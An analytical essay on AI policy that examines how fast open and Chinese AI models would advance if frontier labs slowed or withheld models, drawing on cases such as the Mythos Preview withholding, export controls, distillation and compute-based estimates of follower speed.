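Three different answers are in circulation. The earliest came in the summer, when headlines said that GLM-5.2 had matched Mythos at finding bugs. According to SecureWorld's *Alert*, the comparison covered only targeted detection tasks, mainly for one kind of flaw, in which a website lets a user open someone else's records by changing an identifier. CAISI, the American government's testing centre, judged that GLM-5.2 probably led the open models on cybersecurity but was still well behind the strongest closed ones, including the publicly available Opus 4.8.

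The second answer is GLM-5.3, which Z.ai had launched by mid-August. Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks while outside security partners tested the model, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. In September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote for Anthropic in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that models as capable as Mythos Preview "have now arrived". They judged this by whether a model could build a complete working attack without human help. An experiment by Epoch AI supports this. GLM-5.3 studied security fixes for the Firefox browser that users hadn't yet received, and built working attacks on six versions for about $1,000 each. By this standard, open models took four to five months to match Mythos Preview.

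By the third standard, open models still hadn't caught up in late October. Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3 a score of 160, above GPT-5.4 from March but below GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced more than six months earlier. By then, the top score for a closed model had reached 171. Epoch AI warns that some of these scores come from only a few tests.

#### What the case supports

GPT-5.5 is a useful comparison because it appeared at nearly the same time as Mythos Preview, had nearly the same ability, and was available to anyone. If withholding Mythos Preview had kept open models from matching it, they should by now have matched GPT-5.5 but not Mythos. In October they had matched neither. The lag of six to seven months is also within the range that AISI had found for earlier models, all of them public. So nothing suggests that withholding the model slowed followers much, though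 a delay of a month or two could easily go undetected in these figures.

The case is a weaker test of distillation than it appears, because Z.ai had other closed models to learn from. Anthropic says Z.ai was collecting exchanges with Claude in June and July, partly to improve at cybersecurity. If so, the developer that came closest to Mythos Preview was training on less capable models from the same family. Z.ai could still learn from several good models after the best one was withheld, so the case is little evidence of what would happen if followers had no strong closed model to learn from.

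Kimi K3 is a more striking comparison outside cybersecurity. Moonshot announced it on 15 July, 14 weeks after Mythos Preview, and it scored above Fable 5 on SemiAnalysis's tests of agents. Fable had been public for only 17 days by then, so its outputs can't account for most of K3's score. Some of the score may come from the outputs of older Claude models and some from tuning, since the people who ran the tests judged K3 less favorably.

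Compute also grew during the same months. Epoch AI estimates that the world has been adding AI compute about 2.5 times faster each year since 2024, and Moonshot's models grew sharply between K2.6 and K3. A follower with growing compute can lose a source of model outputs to train on and still keep its lag constant, in which case the measured lag would not show the loss.

Every lag here is also measured from a closed model's release, but leaders often finish a model long before then. SemiAnalysis notes that OpenAI held GPT-4 for 218 days after training it. If Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February, as SemiAnalysis supposes, it waited almost four months before releasing Fable. A longer wait shortens the measured lag even if followers are no faster, so an index that leaves out unreleased models will tend to show the gap narrowing when leaders hold more back.

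### The weeks without Claude Fable 5

The June interruption is in one way the best natural experiment of the three cases, because it was sudden and came from outside, so its timing did not depend on followers' progress. On 12 June, three days after Fable 5's launch, the US government put export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had to bar foreign nationals but could not reliably check nationality right away, so it shut both models off for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

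Open models showed no visible slowdown, but the 19-day interruption was far too short for that to be evidence either way. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June, and Moonshot announced K3 two weeks after Fable came back. In the simple model's case A, where followers mostly copy, copying supplies 0.8 points of progress a month, so 19 days without any copying would set them back half a point, or about two weeks of the leader's progress. In case B, where they mostly innovate, the setback would be about six days. Nobody can measure the lag precisely enough to detect a two-week setback or distinguish it from a six-day one.

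Even those figures are too high, because only one company's newest models went offline. The law firm Greenberg Traurig noted that Anthropic's other models, including Opus 4.8, stayed available throughout, as did OpenAI's and Google's. Followers also had only three days to start using Fable, so few can have come to depend on it.

By the same arithmetic, if all copying stopped while the leader kept going, a follower six months behind would be almost 11 months behind after half a year in case A and about eight months behind in case B. Those results are three months apart, but the 90% interval around Epoch AI's average for 2023 to 2025 was more than four months wide. Distinguishing the two cases would probably take a year or more in which every leader withheld its best models together, while followers' chip supply stayed roughly predictable. The three cases of withholding so far lasted between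 three weeks and a few months, and each involved a single company.

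## Forecasts of what followers would do if leaders slowed down

No leader has paused long enough to show how fast followers advance alone, so anyone who proposes a slowdown has to guess *g*, the followers' own rate of progress as a share of the leaders' full speed. People rarely state their guess, but their arguments often include enough numbers to work it out.

### Gwern's claim that China was not racing

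In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as people at every kind of mental work. One of its members said that China was racing towards AGI. Garrison Lovely's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, published in Obsolete, found nothing in the commission's 793-page report to support this. China's 2017 national AI plan aimed for the country to lead the world by 2030, but it set a target of 1 trillion yuan (about $190 billion) for the industry, which Lovely considered an ordinary industrial goal.

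Gwern Branwen, who wrote his pessimistic sketch of Chinese AI in the same month, commented on Lovely's article, drawing on a podcast by Steve Hsu, a physicist who had just met investors, officials and researchers in China. Gwern wrote that Chinese science avoids risky leaps but does world-class follow-up once it has a clear target, and that nobody there would spend a billion dollars on a single training run without explicit support from the top of government. He argued that China could let the Americans build AGI and then "scoop up the results, and scale it all out cost-effectively".

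Gwern then asked what the Americans would do after winning. He argued that their AGI would show other governments that AGI was possible, reveal much about how to build it and give them a reason to hurry. In *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, his edited version of the comment, he compares this to the atomic bomb, which every other power wanted once one country had it. This is the ratchet objection applied to governments, except that the makers of open models are already trying to catch up, while the governments Gwern describes would start only after seeing a leader succeed.

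In Gwern's account, followers therefore have a *g* near zero until a leader shows that AGI works, and then *g* jumps. If he is right, nobody else would aim for AGI while the leaders held back, so the level that anyone reached would stay lower for that whole time.

#### What Hsu had said

Larks (2024) reposted the comment on the Effective Altruism Forum as *Gwern on creating your own AI race and China's Fast Follower strategy*. A commenter there, 1a3orn, objected that Gwern was a "somewhat lossy reflection" of Hsu and quoted the podcast's transcript.

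The transcript supports the objection. Hsu reported "quiet confidence" among the people he met that China would get its AI training done and would not fall far behind in the race for AGI. Gwern read this confidence as apathy. Hsu said the government had national plans to build data centres, power them and make their chips at home. He also thought American chip controls had helped China's chip industry by forcing its companies to work together.

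Hsu later clarified his view in one of Lovely's threads. He wrote that China does go after big breakthroughs when they are obvious, that AI is one of them, and that government and industry plan together to stay at the frontier, including in AGI. He did agree with Gwern that few people at the top of the Chinese government expect AI to bring either catastrophe or a sudden transformation of the world.

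In Hsu's version, *g* is well above zero and depends more on Chinese plans than on American demonstrations. If so, a slower frontier would change when followers reach a given capability, but not whether they do. Neither man gave figures, and Hsu said he couldn't share most of what he had learned on the trip.

#### What has happened since

DeepSeek released R1 two months after the exchange. In 2025, *Why Were We Wrong About China and AI?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, accused the forum's members of underestimating Chinese AI and refusing to admit it. Lovely replied in the comments that R1 had not advanced the frontier, so it didn't clearly contradict Gwern, though he thought one part of Gwern's comment had held up less well. He also thought DeepSeek's success had made the Chinese leadership more interested in AGI. In his view, a state that was really racing would do something dramatic, such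 as moving much of the country's compute into one national project.

Gwern was right that Chinese developers would mostly follow. R1 and Kimi K3 both improved on kinds of model American companies had introduced. He also seems to have been right about billion-dollar training runs, though mainly because followers haven't needed one. If an H100 chip costs $2 an hour and runs at a third of its peak speed, the compute estimated earlier for pretraining K3 would cost roughly $20 million to $50 million.

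Gwern was wrong about how much Chinese companies would spend, since Rhodium Group expects the large ones to double their spending on AI infrastructure this year. He also expected China to catch up "a few years later", but followers are now months behind. They might be closer than he expected because they do more of their own research or because they copy faster, and his forecast isn't enough to tell which.

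Scott Alexander's 2025 Astral Codex Ten essay, *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, describes fast following as China's deliberate plan until it can match American chip production. China expects that to take about ten years. In the meantime, it tries to keep its models one to two years behind instead of four to five, with the help of smuggled chips and stolen advances. It hopes to win by using those models in factories, robots and weapons.

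The essay gives no date for when the wider gap would open. If the extra three years built up over the decade, followers without American help would make seven years of progress in ten, so *g* would be about 0.7, the same as in case B of the simple model. *g* would be higher if they kept the smuggled chips, which a pause by the AI companies wouldn't remove. The one-to-two-year lag was too long, at least for models, since most measurements in 2026 put it well under a year.

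### What the pacing proposals assume

#### Amodei and Anthropic

In September 2026, Dario Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. He proposed three steps: outside evaluators would work inside each frontier company, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and governments would then seek a global agreement, including with China. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, and that the United States could take that time without losing its lead.

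In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a halt as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. This seems to conflict with Anthropic's statement in July that China can't build more powerful models than America's without American chips. If that remained true indefinitely, a halt wouldn't let China overtake America.

The two positions are consistent if followers would advance alone, but more slowly than a paced frontier. A leader keeps its lead as long as it moves faster than *g*. If *g* is between 0.2 and 0.6, as followers' compute growth suggested, a frontier at 70% of full speed would stay ahead, while a halted one would eventually lose its lead. Amodei's conclusion is therefore about timing, and it depends on the value of *g*, which he doesn't state in either argument; the conclusion would fail if *g* were 0.9.

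Amodei also makes an admission in the November essay that bears on the ratchet objection. He says a leading company can pull others towards better safety practices more forcefully, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". Anthropic has a commercial interest in denying this, so the admission is good evidence that leaders speed up their rivals. Amodei doesn't say by how much, and "the field" presumably means OpenAI and Google as much as the makers of open models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks Anthropic therefore induces others to race towards both better safety and faster progress, and points out that a company can set a good example from second place.

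According to Mowshowitz, Amodei's answer to worries about China is that America has other ways to slow it down and enough of an advantage to take precautions. The essay backs three bills that would tighten controls on chips. Tighter controls make pacing safer for the American lead by lowering *g* itself, and they would delay open models more than pacing alone would.

#### A lead of one to two years

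Anthropic published a more specific forecast in May. The company said the United States might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 if it stopped chip smuggling, access to chips in foreign data centres and distillation. If followers start six months behind, copying stops at once, and the leaders keep their speed for two years, the lag grows by 24 × (1 − *g*) months, where *g* is the followers' speed as a fraction of the leaders' speed. A final lag of 12 months implies a *g* of 0.75, and one of 24 months implies 0.25.

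Anthropic puts more weight on distillation than any other company does, yet its forecast implies that followers would keep a quarter to three quarters of the leaders' speed without it. The range would be somewhat higher for a pause, because the forecast also assumes that followers lose access to foreign chips. Anthropic expects China to match the American models of 2028 in 2029 or 2030.

In late November, the journalist Sayem Ahmed reported a smaller effect in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026), which puts the possible lag at up to nine months as export controls and the crackdown on distillation take hold.

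Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* doubts that restrictions can preserve a lead. It estimates that the gap was initially 12 to 14 months and shrank to two to three months by 2026, while the United States kept tightening its chip controls. It also argues that rivals will copy AGI, just as the Soviet Union ended America's nuclear monopoly after four years. Its estimate of two to three months is shorter than nearly every measurement of how far open models lag. The narrowing is also weak evidence about the effect of chip controls, because copying and better software could have made up for the lost hardware. Anthropic makes the same argument in calling for a crackdown on distillation.

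#### Homegrown and American-derived capability

tilmanr and Schaeffer come closest to asking about the right quantity. Their post of 1 December considers what would happen if American companies slowed down together and China made no deal. They think the usual question, how many months Chinese models are behind, matters less than what the gap would become in that case. Their division of Chinese capability into homegrown and American-derived parts is an attempt to find out, and the homegrown part corresponds roughly to *g*.

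The division is hard to apply to one item on their list, the help Chinese engineers get from American models in their daily work. This help counts as American-derived, but it speeds up homegrown research. An estimate of *g* based on what followers do today would therefore be too high if the leaders withheld their models, but not if they only stopped improving them.

tilmanr and Schaeffer single out distillation because it may matter a lot and is easier to fix than the other American contributions. The simple model suggests how much this could add to a slowdown. If the leaders halved their pace, a mostly copying follower (case A) would reach level 9.6 after 24 months. If the United States also managed to halve the rate of copying, the follower would reach 7.2. For a mostly innovating follower (case B), the same measure would reduce the level only from 13.1 to 12.3. So the case for fixing distillation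 first depends on the same unknown as the case for slowing down.

#### Followers who can't move without a leader

*America First* starts from the lowest value of *g*. In its simplest version, Chinese progress follows American progress so closely that slowing American models would slow everyone. If *g* were exactly zero, a halt would leave open models permanently at the level of the last American model they could learn from. With any *g* above zero, a halt would only delay their progress past that level.

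The author doesn't insist that the figure is zero, calls the Chinese teams extremely talented, and says that American outputs can't explain all of Kimi K3's abilities. The essay's proportions are based on a rough estimate that the researcher Gavin Leech posted online, and the author describes the whole argument as speculation.

It also proposes a more modest step than a halt, in which American companies would agree to make new capabilities public more slowly while continuing their internal research. This would delay what others can learn from and preserve the American lead. It is close to the scenario in which leaders advance but withhold their models. SemiAnalysis thinks nothing stays secret forever, but it describes rivals studying models that a leader has already released. There is no sign that withholding Claude Mythos Preview slowed followers much, but within 16 days they had GPT-5.5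 to learn from. An agreement among all the leaders would remove that alternative.

At the other end, Beren Millidge argues in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* that followers could replace the outputs of American models, which implies a high *g* if leaders withhold those outputs. The argument applies less to a world in which leaders stop making discoveries, because followers would then lose new methods as well.

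#### Parrack's argument from compute

Parrack, writing for the research organisation Forethought in October, gives the most direct figures for calculating *g*. The United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China, and a leading American company has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart. Research speed rises less than proportionally with compute, because researchers can't run everything in parallel. Parrack estimates that the 3.5-fold advantage makes research about 1.9 times as fast when the two companies' models are equally good. This is close to a square-root rule, under which four times the compute doubles the speed.

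The Chinese company does research at 1/1.9, or 53%, of the American company's speed. If research speed is a fair guide to progress, *g* is about 0.53, in the upper part of the range estimated from compute growth. The American company could then run its research at 53% of full speed without ever losing its lead, using only 29% of its compute. Parrack proposes using the rest of the compute for safety and security.

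The United States would also have far more compute left than China for running AI. If China had one unit of compute and the United States nine, and each used half a unit for research, China would have half a unit left and the United States 8.5, which is the source of Parrack's figure of 17 times. If three American companies each used half a unit, the United States would have 15 times as much left as China.

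Parrack's conclusion is about America's relative position if it slows down, but the same numbers also give a forecast for open models. With a *g* of 0.53 and a six-month lag, halving the frontier's speed would mean followers take about three years to reach the level they would otherwise have reached in two. This is a considerable delay, but it does not lower the level they can eventually reach.

Parrack examines the objection that China might pool its compute while American companies could not. If four American companies shared their country's nine units equally and China put its one unit into a single project, each American company would have only 2.25 times the Chinese project's compute and, by the square-root rule, 1.5 times its research speed. The Chinese project's *g* would rise to about 0.66. Pooling on that scale is close to what Lovely said would count as a state race.

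More seriously, the 1.9 figure leaves out copying. Parrack says the American lead is worth little if China can take most of it overnight by distilling models or stealing weights and methods, and treats pacing as a chance to improve security before that happens. But under Parrack's definition of pacing, companies keep deploying AI, so followers could keep distilling its outputs unless the companies found a way to stop them.

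### Who would pay for followers' research

All these estimates assume that followers would keep investing at about their present rate. If Gwern is right that followers invest heavily only after a leader has shown that it pays, this assumption is the main uncertainty.

The Chinese government's interest in AI doesn't depend entirely on American success. Its plan to lead in AI by 2030 dates from 2017, three years before GPT-3. But it was a plan for industry in general and, as Obsolete notes, not for superintelligence. If Lovely is right that DeepSeek changed the Chinese leadership's mind, a Chinese company's success had the effect Gwern expected from an American AGI. DeepSeek's R1 was a response to OpenAI's o1, so the frontier leaders contributed to that success, but the government might respond to the next Chinese success even if no American one had prompted it.

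Some advocates of selling chips to China argue that too large an American lead would push chip independence from perhaps fifth among China's national priorities to first. Astral Codex Ten rejects this as too clever a reason to give up an advantage. If the argument is correct, though, a slower frontier would reduce the pressure on China to catch up, and *g* would fall a little.

Investors have more direct reasons to watch the leaders. China Money Network's *Chinese AI Models Lag Behind U.S. Rivals in Revenue* (2026) gives Rhodium's estimates of annual recurring revenue (recent monthly revenue multiplied by 12) and of what investors will pay for it.

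| Company | Annual recurring revenue | Valuation as a multiple of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $65 billion | 21 |
| OpenAI | $40 billion | 34 |
| ByteDance (AI only) | $4 billion | not given |
| Alibaba (AI only) | $2.4 billion | not given |
| Z.ai | $1.8 billion | not given |
| Moonshot AI | $1 billion | 50 |
| MiniMax | $0.8 billion | not given |
| DeepSeek | $0.5 billion | 163 |

At Anthropic's multiple, Moonshot would be worth about $21 billion instead of $50 billion, and DeepSeek about $10 billion instead of the reported $74 billion.

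Investors pay that premium largely because of what the leaders already earn, and a slowdown wouldn't erase that evidence. Customers already spend more than $100 billion a year on models as good as the leaders' current ones, so a follower would still have good reason to build one. That reason might even be stronger, because the leaders' products would be improving more slowly and a cheaper rival could take their customers. Once the follower caught up, though, nobody would have shown what a more capable model could do or what people would pay for it, and a company with a tenth of the leaders' revenue would have to find out at its own expense.

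This suggests that *g* would more likely fall by half when followers caught up than on the day the leader stopped, as the simple model assumed. Followers would still catch up after about 12 months in case A and 7 months in case B, and then slow down. The next 12 points would take ten years in case A and almost three in case B. The delay would therefore be small for capabilities like today's and large for much more advanced ones, but those would still arrive eventually unless investors lost interest altogether.

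### Whether a follower in the lead would still publish

A follower that caught up with or overtook the leaders would also have to decide whether to keep releasing its models openly. The ratchet objection rests on the assumption that someone would keep doing so.

Publishing weights makes most sense for a company whose model isn't the best. It can't charge the leader's prices, but it can win users who want a cheap model they can run and modify themselves. According to Asia Society, four of the six most-used models in April 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that sends users' requests to many companies' models, were Chinese, which it attributes to their low cost and the demand for capable open models. That popularity hasn't brought in much money. A company with the best model would have more to gain by keeping it private, as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do. DeepSeek is also preparing to list its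 shares in Shanghai, after which its shareholders will probably care more about revenue.

The evidence on whether open developers switch to closed release is mixed. Anthropic wrote in May that Chinese developers seemed to be moving away from open release and keeping their best models to themselves, as Alibaba has begun to do. Two months later, Moonshot released Kimi K3 and posted the weights within two weeks. Chris McGuire, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, called it probably both the most capable Chinese model and the best open-weight one. Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro in the autumn and had posted its weights by early November. Meta is the clearest precedent for a company openly releasing a model as capable as the best closed one, which it did with Llama 3.1, though it has since wavered on open release.

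Being close to the frontier doesn't stop a company from publishing its models, but no developer has yet published its best model while holding a clear lead. Followers would be most likely to gain a clear lead in a long slowdown, particularly if they mostly innovate. In case B, the follower overtakes a leader moving at half speed after about 18 months. If it then kept its models private, open models would again trail the best closed model, which would now be Chinese.

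Open models can keep advancing as long as one developer near the top keeps publishing. At present that is mainly Moonshot, whose Kimi K3.1 Pro is far ahead of DeepSeek's and Z.ai's models on Artificial Analysis's index. If Moonshot alone stopped publishing, open models could be delayed by months, whatever the frontier leaders did.

Governments could also determine how capable open models become. Anthropic wants mandatory safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, and says this would work only if China took part. If such tests stopped companies from publishing models above some level of danger, they would limit open models even while followers continued their own research. If frontier leaders slowed down, governments would have more time to agree on that limit.

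### AI that does the research

Most evidence on how fast followers would progress on their own comes from a period when people did the research, and that is changing. Amodei says that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI systems increasingly help build their successors. His November proposals include a speed limit to prevent AI from taking over the whole process.

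AI systems that do research run on chips, so this shift favours whoever has more chips. Followers are closest to leaders in talent. Anthropic describes the talent in Chinese companies as world-class and their compute as the constraint. If models do more of the research, talent will matter less, and the tenfold difference in compute that Epoch AI finds between individual developers will matter more. By Parrack's square-root rule, ten times the compute would make research about three times as fast. Leaders can also use their best models internally before anyone else has them. The rule leaves out this advantage because it assumes leaders and followers have equally good models.

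Followers benefit too, because they can use closed models in their research, either by paying for them where the seller allows it or by getting round the restrictions. Anthropic says that Chinese developers already use American models to speed up their own research. Open models can replace closed ones for some of this work. A developer who lost access to Claude and GPT could still use Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is good at programming but probably worse than they are at science.

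The effect on the lag depends on whether the leaders slow down. Suppose AI tripled the leaders' speed and doubled the followers' own rate, while copying stayed just as strong. The lag would settle at 6.5 months of progress at the leaders' new speed in case A, about what it is now, and at almost 11 months in case B. It would be longer in case B because a follower that relies on its own research falls behind most when the leaders' research speeds up more than its own.

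Suppose instead that an agreement held the leaders to their old speed, and followers outside it still doubled their own rate. In case A the gap would shrink from 6 points to 4.5. In case B followers would gain 1.4 points a month on their own, more than the leaders, and would overtake them in about 11 months. A speed limit that keeps the leaders ahead today might not keep them ahead a year from now, and the 53% derived from Parrack's figures could soon be out of date.

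AI that can do research also makes leaders' past advances more useful to followers. A published method helps a follower build one kind of model, but a model that can do research speeds up every later project once anyone can download it or something like it. If the leaders stopped tomorrow, followers would keep the tools the leaders had already helped them build, so they would progress faster than if the leaders had stopped a year earlier. An early slowdown would therefore delay followers more than a late one of the same length.
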